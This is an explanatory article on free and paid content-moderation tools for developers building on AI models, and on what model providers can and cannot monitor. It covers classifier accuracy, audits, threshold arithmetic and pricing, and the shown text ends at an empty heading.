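# Free safety tools for AI developers, and what a model provider can and cannot monitor

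## Providers, developers and the traffic between them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make large AI models and run their own products on them, such as ChatGPT. They also sell access to the models to other companies, which use them to build customer-service assistants, games, toys and homework apps. A company that sells access is a provider, and a customer that builds an app is a developer. People in the field often call developers "downstream" because their products come after the model. The person using the app is the end user, who usually has a contract with the developer but not with the provider.

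A developer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for sending requests to another company's computers and getting answers back. The traffic is the prompts that go in and the outputs that come out. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) points out that AI services sold this way are general and that almost anyone can buy them in a few clicks. The same object-recognition service may therefore help one customer run a warehouse and another run video surveillance, and the provider may never have spoken to either.

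Harmful content can come from the end user, who may type threats or ask for help with a crime, or from the model, which may produce something unfit for a child. Providers both inspect traffic themselves and give developers tools, some of them free, that detect harmful content. How well either approach works depends a good deal on who holds the traffic, and at what point.

### One message through a homework app

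A thirteen-year-old who is stuck on fractions might type "I can't do this, I want to die" to the chat tutor in a homework app. This is probably exasperation, but the child may mean it.

Her phone sends the message to the developer's server rather than straight to the provider. Each request to the API carries a key, a secret code that identifies the developer's account, and anyone who extracted the key from a phone app could run up bills in the developer's name. In *Best practices for API key safety*, OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep keys out of browsers and mobile apps and to route requests through their own server. As a side effect, the developer holds every message in readable form, along with whatever else it knows about the pupil, such as her name, her school and what she asked last week.

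Developers largely decide who else may read their users' conversations. *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, a help page from the education non-profit Khan Academy, lists the adults who are alerted when a child's conversation with its AI tutor is flagged. If the child has access through a parent, the parent gets an email. If access comes through a school district, the email goes to the teacher who set the assignment, or to the pupil's primary teachers if there was no assignment. Districts can also choose to have administrators told about severe cases. The list does not include OpenAI, whose technology Khan Academy uses for the flagging.

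The developer's server sends the pupil's message on to the provider. Before that, the developer's software can add instructions (be patient, stick to maths, don't give the answer away), include earlier turns of the conversation and strip out names. OpenAI encrypts data in transit between its customers and itself, so a stranger on the network cannot read it. This protection lasts only until the message arrives. For OpenAI's regional addresses in the United States and Europe, it ends at Cloudflare, a network company that decrypts the traffic inside the chosen region on OpenAI's behalf.

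The provider's computers check the key, run the model on the text and send back an answer. Javadi and colleagues sorted what a provider could inspect into the request, the response, metadata such as the time, the size of the request and the network address it came from, and the usage profiles a provider could build from these. Providers already collect some of this data because they bill by use. For the homework app, the network address belongs to the developer's server, not the girl's phone.

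So the provider can see what she writes but usually doesn't know who she is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stands for one end user. It asks them to hash the username or email address first (scramble it into a code) so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. The identifier is optional. Without it, OpenAI sees a single developer's account sending thousands of messages and can't reliably tell which of them come from the same child.

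By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs. It says these can hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it, and that some customers can get approval to keep their content out. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, access to this data is limited to authorised OpenAI employees and specialised contractors under a duty of confidentiality. ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, read OpenAI's terms in much the same way in July 2026.

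The answer then returns through the developer's server, which can check, change or withhold it before anything appears on the phone.

A developer can also rent the model from a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs other companies' models for its own customers. The pupil's message then goes to the cloud platform, and the maker of the model may never receive it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a model-hosting service called Amazon Bedrock. Its *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the model provider's software into accounts that AWS staff operate, and that the provider has no access to prompts, outputs or logs there. For a few models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic normally requires the customer to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. *Data retention* states that even then, AWS does not share the content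 with the model's provider.

### Moderation tools and provider monitoring

Moderation tools and provider monitoring both check content along this route. They are easy to confuse because both rely on classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, often with a score between 0 and 1. A moderation tool is software that the developer calls to learn whether a text or image is harmful, and the developer decides what to do with the result. In provider monitoring, the provider itself inspects traffic to find misuse and enforce its rules.

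A moderation tool can score messages for harm but leave the developer to decide which scores require action. Levonian and Henkel (2024), in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, describe this arrangement in Rori, a maths tutor that middle-school pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda use over WhatsApp. They added a short conversation about learning through practice, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their software checked every message, from pupil or model, against a list of swear words and then with OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an address within an API), which returned scores for eleven categories of harm. The researchers themselves set the score at which each category would trigger action, after 17 educators and system designers had tried to make the tutor misbehave over 57 conversations.

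They also chose what happened when a pupil's message exceeded a threshold. If the threshold was for ordinary harassment, the software didn't send the message to GPT-3.5 and asked the pupil for something more appropriate. If it was for self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, the software ended the chat with a notice that a real person needed to look at it, and emailed an alert to staff. Another developer with the same scores could have shown a helpline number or done nothing.

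In the public trial, from February to May 2024, 8,168 pupils wrote 54,384 messages. The filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 and marked only one as high risk. The team investigated that message and found violent language that deserved a correction but no sign of self-harm. The count was probably low partly because the researchers planned the phases of the conversation and capped it at ten turns. Pupils using a chatbot without those limits might well send more harmful messages.

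Khan Academy similarly sends every Khanmigo interaction through a moderation API with thresholds it can adjust, according to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, and its support team reviews flagged conversations by hand. Khan Academy acknowledges in *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?* that the system sometimes flags messages it should have let through. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as input to their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. Developers can now request scores together with a model's answer, but the model still generates the answer no matter how high the question scores.

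Providers monitor requests whether or not the developer asks them to. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a developer's account repeatedly reaches a high threshold, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually beyond seven days, it cuts off the developer's access to the model. If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual end user instead, but it currently has no way to unblock them. Individual blocking is meant for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, not for behavior such as a child's outburst over fractions.

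Monitoring can also detect patterns that no single message would reveal. Javadi and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a customer who sends images at a very high rate, or has the service analyse a great many different faces, may be running mass surveillance even if each image is innocent. A provider can compare a customer's current behaviour with its past behaviour or with that of other customers, whereas the developer of one homework app can see only its own traffic. The researchers say providers have reason to monitor, mainly to protect their reputation and enforce their terms. They also note that customers may object to the scrutiny, and that a provider that learns of something illegal may acquire a duty to act on it, which makes it tempting to "play dumb".

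OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log for the endpoints that generate text but not for the moderation endpoint. If someone rebuilt Rori on those terms today, a pupil's abusive message would go to the moderation endpoint, and the developer's software would then drop it before it reached the model, so it would never appear in OpenAI's log. A careful developer can therefore unintentionally keep its users' worst messages out of the provider's monitoring.

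Using the tool doesn't give developers immunity either. *New feature*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, discusses the option to get scores along with an answer. In it, a developer warned that the option helps with outputs one might not want to show but "doesn't protect you from OpenAI". Requests that developers let through still count against their accounts.

### The 2022 announcement

OpenAI launched its free moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced it in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. It gave API developers access to classifiers, built on OpenAI's GPT models, that detected sexual, hateful and violent text and text promoting self-harm. Developers could make one call to these classifiers instead of spending a long time building their own. Inworld, which makes AI characters for games and virtual worlds, already used the endpoint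 to keep its characters suitable for their audiences. The offer covered everything that OpenAI's API generated, and Markov, Zhang and colleagues presented it as part of the company's commitment to a safer "AI ecosystem". They also said that OpenAI did "not support monitoring of third-party traffic" for the time being.

Third-party traffic is traffic that does not pass through the provider's own API. The sentence could be a product rule that bars developers from using the free tool on content from elsewhere, such as posts on a message board or the output of another company's model. It could also mean that OpenAI cannot inspect traffic that nobody sends it.

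OpenAI was stating a product rule, and by "monitoring" it meant what developers do with the tool. For some time, its documentation offered the moderation endpoint free for "monitoring the inputs and outputs of OpenAI APIs" and added, "We currently disallow other use cases". A developer quoted this in the forum thread *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?*. The ban implies that other uses were technically possible.

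The classifier works on any text a developer sends, whoever or whatever wrote it, so it could check content from outside OpenAI's API. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported that OpenAI charged a fee for this use, and that NGL, an anonymous messaging service for young people, was using the endpoint to detect bullying in messages written by humans. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools*, published a day later, describes the same use as a beta with fees and some restrictions. The announcement on OpenAI's website mentions neither the fee nor NGL, and its words "not support" seem inconsistent with both reports. Perhaps OpenAI edited the text after the reporters had seen it. In any case, the limit was a choice about whom to serve and on what terms, and OpenAI has since relaxed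 it. In the thread *Is the moderation API available for non OpenAI related content?*, its support staff told a developer that the origin of the content did not matter.

Relaxing the rule did not let OpenAI see anything that developers don't send it. Suppose the homework app's developer leaves OpenAI and installs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own server. The pupil's message now goes from her phone to that server and back. The developer may still send a copy to the free endpoint and act on the scores, but OpenAI receives only the text the developer chooses to send, and rewording its terms would not change that. A developer who is misusing a model has a strong reason to send nothing.

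This arrangement raises three questions. Should providers give their safety tools away, even to developers who use someone else's model? How much can a provider see, on its own API and beyond it? And if the girl who typed that she wanted to die got back only a cheerful hint about common denominators, who would be responsible, the developer who ignored the score or never asked for one, or the provider whose model produced the hint?

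## How moderation tools for developers work

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint runs on the company's computers and scores messages using its own harm categories. Other moderation tools are models that developers download and run themselves, sometimes with rules they have written.

### A call to OpenAI's endpoint

The developer's server checks the pupil's message about fractions by sending it to the moderation endpoint and specifying a model, normally omni-moderation-latest. The request can contain text, images of up to 20 MB, or both. The model doesn't classify audio, so an app that children talk to has to transcribe their speech first.

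According to OpenAI, the reply starts with an overall flag, which is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful. It then gives a true-or-false flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, and shows whether each score applies to the text, the image or both. The categories cover harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with narrower categories for subjects such as threats and graphic violence. Self-harm has three categories: content that promotes or depicts it, instructions for it, and statements by someone who is doing it or intends to.

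If the pupil's message fits any category, it is the one for intent. But an exasperated child and a suicidal one may type the same eight words, and a classifier that receives only those words can't distinguish between them. Its score measures the model's confidence that the text fits the category, not how much danger the child is in.

Some scores of 0 are misleading because only six of the thirteen categories work on images. If a developer sends an image without text, the other seven come back as 0. A photograph of a threatening note would score 0 for harassment, for example, because the model doesn't check images for harassment. The category for sexual content involving minors is also text-only. OpenAI tells developers never to send known or suspected child sexual abuse material to this model, and offers approved organisations a separate image classifier.

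The developer then decides how to respond to the results. The simplest software blocks anything with the overall flag. More careful software uses the category scores. A homework app, for example, might block threats, send messages that suggest self-harm to a counsellor, and ignore violence in a question about the Battle of the Somme. OpenAI's example of a flagged image is a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8, which an app for film students would presumably allow.

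Moderation tools can flag harmless text. According to the title of an April 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the word "elimination" in a maths query triggered flags for self-harm and violence. Elimination is a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, so a homework app could run into this problem regularly.

A developer's thresholds can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. Suppose a developer alerts staff at a self-harm score of 0.4, and an upgrade lowers the score of a typical worrying message from 0.45 to 0.35. Those messages will no longer trigger alerts, and no error will appear. The developer could detect the change by keeping a few hundred labelled messages and rescoring them periodically.

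Moderation tools sometimes fail to return a score. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) records a ninety-minute incident on 6 June 2025. Developers have to decide in advance whether to hold messages during such a failure or let them through unchecked.

### Scores that arrive with the answer

Since 2026, developers have been able to request moderation scores together with a model's answer instead of making a separate call. They get one set of results for the input and another for the output. The model answers regardless of the scores, so the developer's software has to hold the answer back until it has checked them. A developer who wants to stop a message before it reaches the model, as the team behind the maths tutor Rori did, still needs to call the moderation endpoint first.

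The option works poorly with streaming, in which an app displays an answer a few words at a time as the model produces it. OpenAI delivers the scores only once the whole output is ready, and by then the pupil has read most of it. The developer can make her wait until the whole answer has been checked, or show the text as it arrives and delete it if the score is high.

A good answer can also trigger a flag. If the model declines to discuss methods of suicide and suggests a helpline, its reply is still about suicide, and OpenAI warns that refusals can set off the classifier. Software that suppresses every flagged output might then hide the helpline suggestion from a child who needs it.

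If the moderation step fails, the reply contains an error instead of scores, and code that doesn't check for the error could treat the missing flag as a clean result. When a model operates other software through tools, the scores cover what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description.

### How OpenAI built the classifier

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described how they made the first version. They took a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, each scoring one category of harm. Most of the work went into finding and labelling examples.

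Harmful text is rare. In a sample of user prompts from OpenAI's traffic, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, labelling 10,000 random prompts would turn up only about four involving self-harm on average, far too few to train on.

They solved this with active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose what people label next. They masked personal information in a large random batch of traffic and had the model score it. They then had people label a mixture of random prompts, prompts with high scores, and prompts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process. In a test over three rounds, about 40% of the prompts chosen this way contained some kind of harm, compared with 3.4% of prompts chosen at random.

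To check the labels, the team audited ten examples in each category that people had labelled harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful. Random spot checks were of little use, because a labeller who marked everything harmless would be right nearly every time. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Where a model's score conflicted with a human label, they rechecked a sample, and if more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, they had people relabel all the disputed examples.

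For some categories they could find almost no examples, even in public collections, so they had GPT-3 write some. The templates they used specified, for instance, a forum post by a teenage girl about a friend who had hurt herself the week before. People then labelled the results.

Invented text also helped reduce bias. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers generated pairs of sentences that made the same insulting remark about a group of people and about an object, such as a black blanket, so that the word "black" alone would no longer predict hate. But adding a lot of machine-written text without human labels made the classifier worse.

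The 2022 classifier still handled deliberate misspellings poorly, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, which is built on GPT-4o and accepts images. It is more accurate than its predecessor, especially outside English. OpenAI still trains it with real traffic, active learning, expert labels and synthetic text.

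### What OpenAI's accuracy figures mean

Two measures describe how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall because the tool catches more harmful items, but it usually lowers precision because the tool also flags more harmless ones.

Researchers can judge a classifier without choosing a single threshold by plotting its precision against its recall at every threshold. The area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 if the classifier scores every harmful item higher than every harmless one. If it guesses at random, the area is roughly the share of harmful items in the test set. An AUPRC of 0.6 would therefore be poor on a test where half the items are harmful, but quite good on one where only 2% are.

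OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area for each category, for text only. It is dated June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests for the model's release in September 2024. Markov and colleagues published results for the 2022 classifier on what appears to be the same public test set, so the two sets of results can be compared.

| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
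|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm, intent | – | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Illicit | – | 0.747 |
| Illicit, violent | – | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Self-harm, instructions | – | 0.673 |
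| Threatening harassment | – | 0.637 |

The newer model is much better at detecting harassment and violence but no better at detecting hate. It scores lowest on threats and self-harm instructions, which a developer would particularly want to catch. These may also be the rarest categories in the test set, which would lower the scores.

OpenAI's table has no breakdown by language and no figures for images. Its tests date from 2024, so they include nothing written by the models of 2026. This matters because developers use the endpoint to check text from language models as well as from people. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors had more trouble with hate speech from newer language models, which have larger vocabularies.

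### What independent audits found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used about five million queries to test moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The test texts came from existing datasets, with roughly equal numbers labeled hateful and harmless. The tests ran between March and August 2024, so the OpenAI results describe the company's previous moderation model, not the current one.

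The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Long, explicit comments | Short, explicit posts | Indirect hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
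| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |

Error rates depended at least as much on the kind of text as on the service. OpenAI's classifier flagged two in five harmless short posts but missed more than half of the indirect hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs. A developer who tested it only on short posts would have thought it too strict.

Poor thresholds probably caused some of the errors. In the indirect collection, OpenAI's classifier scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one 81% of the time. Yet with the threshold applied, it classified only 67% of the texts correctly. Hartmann and colleagues asked providers for better guidance on where to set thresholds.

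Researchers found that words for groups of people, such as "black", raised moderation scores regardless of the rest of the sentence. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though only 200 were hateful. For long comments, OpenAI's scores separated hateful from harmless ones best when the comments were about Latin Americans and worst when they were about LGBTQIA+ people.

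Slurs that a community has reclaimed are hard to moderate because the same word can be an insult or a greeting. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested OpenAI's current moderation model on 300 social-media posts containing one of three slurs, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. The model often gave high harassment and hate scores to posts the judges considered friendly or proud. It gave hate scores near zero to many posts they considered derogatory, especially those with a slur against women. The paper also attributes written explanations to the model, which returns only flags and scores. Its findings about scores are therefore a safer guide to what a developer would get.

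Speakers of languages other than English may get worse protection, but the evidence is mixed. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which introduces a classifier for Singapore's mixture of languages, notes that little is known about how well commercial services handle mixed or less common languages. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested one such service, Tuteliq Detect, on 2,332 invented messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. The messages covered bullying, gambling harm and several kinds of fraud. The service caught 89% of harmful messages in English and at least 93% in each of the other groups. It wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages and 4.3% of harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian, though the second figure is based on only seven errors.

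The speaker's role affected detection more than the language did. The service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators and 90% from victims of ongoing harm, but only 64% of reports by third parties. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings the service offers for them, which may have lowered the figure. Still, the developer of a school app would want to catch a message from a pupil who says her friend is in trouble. The study didn't cover self-harm, and an IT company commissioned it. The service caught only 68% of a small set of messages from a language model that had written none of the others, so the headline figures may be too high.

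### Why most flags can be wrong

Auditors usually test classifiers on collections in which about half the items are harmful. Harmful items are much rarer in real traffic, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose an app handles a million messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its moderation tool catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be a good result in most of the audits above. The tool correctly flags 900 messages and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

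In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless messages that the tool flags, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same tool would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful, but only about 3.5% if 0.04% of the content were self-harm, the rate Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic in 2022.

A higher threshold removes false flags at the price of missing more harm. The exact exchange differs from tool to tool, but it might look like this for the same million messages:

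| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Medium | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag, the low threshold creates about 91 hours of work and the medium threshold about 14. But the medium threshold leaves 200 more harmful messages unreviewed.

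The right threshold depends on what the app does after it flags a message. Showing a helpline number to a child who was only frustrated with fractions does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense for that. Closing her account or calling her parents is more serious, and a developer might reserve those steps for cases that a person has reviewed. An app can use two thresholds for the same category.

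*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) supports this arithmetic with data from real traffic. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The researchers tested several open classifiers, Perspective API and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.1, and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Results were particularly poor for the non-European languages. Many false flags were on tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group, and others were on tweets that quoted hate to discuss it.

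The scores were still useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, a reviewer who read only those 32,000 would find roughly 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones. About one in 22 of the tweets they read would be hateful, compared with one in 345 for someone reading at random. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using classifiers to sort content for human reviewers, not to remove it automatically. A large platform can hire those reviewers, but a developer with a staff of three may have little choice except to automatically remove whatever scores above a threshold.

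### Tools that developers run themselves

Developers can only adjust the thresholds for the categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, not change what it counts as harassment or self-harm. The thirteen categories are fixed, so the endpoint can't help a gaming forum find posts about cheating or a shop find fake reviews.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced an open-weight moderation model, which developers can use to check messages without sending them to OpenAI. The developer supplies a written policy with each message, and the model generates a chain of reasoning about how the policy applies, followed by a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. An ordinary classifier never receives the policy and instead learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under it, so changing the rules requires labelling and training again.

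The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they make the policy ambiguous. The model's verdict can be just 0 or 1, or it can include the rule that applies and a one-sentence explanation, which helps a moderator review it. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) worked best in early testing, although the model can handle about 10,000. Checking several policies at once made it slightly less accurate.

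gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) includes tests in several languages, but these measure how the model behaves in conversation, not how well it classifies content. A developer with pupils in Lagos or Lima would have to test separately how well it classifies content in the languages those pupils use.

### How well gpt-oss-safeguard follows a policy

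In its own tests, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat GPT-5's reasoning model despite being much smaller. They did slightly better than the other models on the test set that OpenAI published in 2022, and slightly worse on a public collection of chatbot queries. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks.

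*SafePyramid*, an independent test by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), gave much worse results. It used 1,000 conversations written with the help of language models and paired each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest had about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The hardest expressed similar rules in invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. A model passed only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation had broken, usually five to seven.

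| Model and method | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is stricter than most developers need. A model that names five of the six rules a message breaks still works for an app that only has to know whether the message is acceptable. The policies were also far longer than the guide recommends, and the hardest ran to more than 2,700 tokens.

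The last row suggests a possible remedy. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and included its exceptions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 2% to 42% on the policies with exceptions. The model could apply most rules but struggled to work out how nearly thirty of them fitted together. This method requires one request per rule, and someone has to decide beforehand which exceptions go with which rules.

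Even a single request takes a lot of computing power by the standards of moderation. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, the numbers in a trained model, and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. According to OpenAI, it fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. A smaller version with 21 billion parameters responds faster. Both can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high depending on how long they are willing to wait.

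OpenAI has the same problem with its internal version, Safety Reasoner. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers like those behind the moderation endpoint, with thresholds low enough to catch nearly everything relevant. Safety Reasoner then examines only what they flag, sometimes after the user has received the answer, to avoid a delay.

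Developers can copy this arrangement. In the example of a million messages, the low threshold produced 10,890 flags, so the slower model would have to process only about 1% of the traffic. It could clear many of the 9,990 false alarms before they reached a person. It could not catch the 100 harmful messages that the first classifier missed, so the first threshold has to be low.

### Ready-made policies for teenagers

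Writing a good policy takes expertise that a small company may lack. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and similar models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on the policies.

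A written rule can make distinctions that a fixed category can't. The policy on dangerous activities, which the ROOST and OpenAI guide prints in full, allows a teenager to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but not where to buy it for the "Benadryl challenge", in which people take too much of it. The policy also allows news reports about the challenge and explanations of why it is dangerous, but it prohibits encouragement, even without instructions. It runs to more than 800 words, well over the length the guide recommends.

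None of the six policies is about suicide or self-harm. The policy on dangerous activities instructs the model to pass cases that overlap with self-harm to another policy, which the developer would have to write or find. For the girl with the fractions, the free endpoint's fixed self-harm categories are therefore more useful than the teen-safety set. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and says they don't include all of its internal rules.

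### Other open-weight classifiers

Several companies publish smaller models for the same job, including Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and IBM (Granite Guardian). One of the newest is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from August 2026, which has about 4 billion parameters. It checks text and images in 12 languages, accepts policies written by the developer and can give reasons on request.

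*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the Nemotron model with its rivals by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Nemotron scored 0.85 on users' text prompts, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.89. When the request included an image, it scored 0.81 and the best alternative scored 0.68. On policies supplied by the user, it scored 0.85 and Granite Guardian scored 0.83. Asking Nemotron for reasons made it slower but not consistently more accurate.

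Nemotron's main attraction is its speed. It took about 33 milliseconds to check a text against a custom policy without giving reasons, a delay no pupil would notice. It wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless images, mostly scanned forms and other documents, which can look like private data. That could be a nuisance in a homework app, where children photograph worksheets.

These models have similar purposes but behave differently. Chance and Chang tested them on posts with reclaimed slurs. WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, marked every one of these posts as harmful. Its makers designed it mainly for exchanges between people and chatbots, not for social media posts. ShieldGemma accepts a written policy, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed slurs were not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but largely because it became more lenient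 towards every post, including the hateful ones.

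## Should safety tools be free?

OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI offer developers their hosted moderation tools for free. Google and Microsoft charge after a free monthly allowance, and Amazon charges for its main text filter from the first message.

The case for free safety tools has four premises. The people a moderation tool protects are mostly not the people who would pay for it. Developers use the tool less if they have to pay for it. The provider has already built a classifier for its own purposes, so sharing it costs little. Any harm from giving it away does not outweigh the benefit.

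### Who bears the harm

The developer of a homework app decides whether to buy a safety filter, but if the app misses a message from a suicidal child, the child suffers. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A developer that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing it.

Developers do face some of the consequences. Parents complain, schools cancel their contracts, and OpenAI can cut off an account after repeated high-risk requests. But a child who wrote that she wanted to die and got a hint about denominators in reply may never tell anyone, so the developer may not find out.

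The premise is sound, but it supports requiring developers to use a safety tool as much as it supports giving them one for free. OpenAI apparently did both in 2022. Weights & Biases reported that many applications built on OpenAI's API had to use the free moderation endpoint.

### What five companies charge

AWS charges $0.15 per 1,000 text units for its standard text filter, according to its August 2026 price list, *Amazon Bedrock*. A unit is up to 1,000 characters. A newer interface costs $0.07. Google Cloud's filter is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and costs $0.10 per million after that, according to *Model Armor*. Microsoft checks 5,000 text records a month for free, each of up to 1,000 characters, and further records cost $0.38 per 1,000, according to Turbo360's guide to Azure costs. Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists its standard moderation model as free, though Mistral charges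 for classifiers that customers train themselves.

Suppose the homework app checks a million messages in a month, averaging 200 characters, or about 50 tokens.

| Service | Terms | Cost of a million short messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Free, with rate limits | $0 |
| Mistral Moderation 2 | Free | $0 |
| Google Model Armor | 2 million tokens free, then $0.10 per million | about $5 |
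| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | $0.15 or $0.07 per 1,000 units | $150 or $70 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 5,000 records free, then about $0.38 per 1,000 | about $380 |

Much of the gap between Google's and Amazon's prices comes from rounding. Amazon bills a short message such as "I can't do this" as a full unit of 1,000 characters, while Google bills by the token. If every message were 1,000 characters long, Google's bill would rise to about $25 and Amazon's would stay at $150. The services also check for somewhat different things, so the table is only a rough guide to value.

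Prices have fallen quickly. Microsoft charged $0.75 per 1,000 text records when it launched its service, according to Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*. Amazon cut the price of its text filter by 80% in December 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Mistral AI went furthest, listing a price of $0.10 per million tokens in *Mistral Moderation* (2024) and listing the successor as free in *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026).

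### Is price the barrier?

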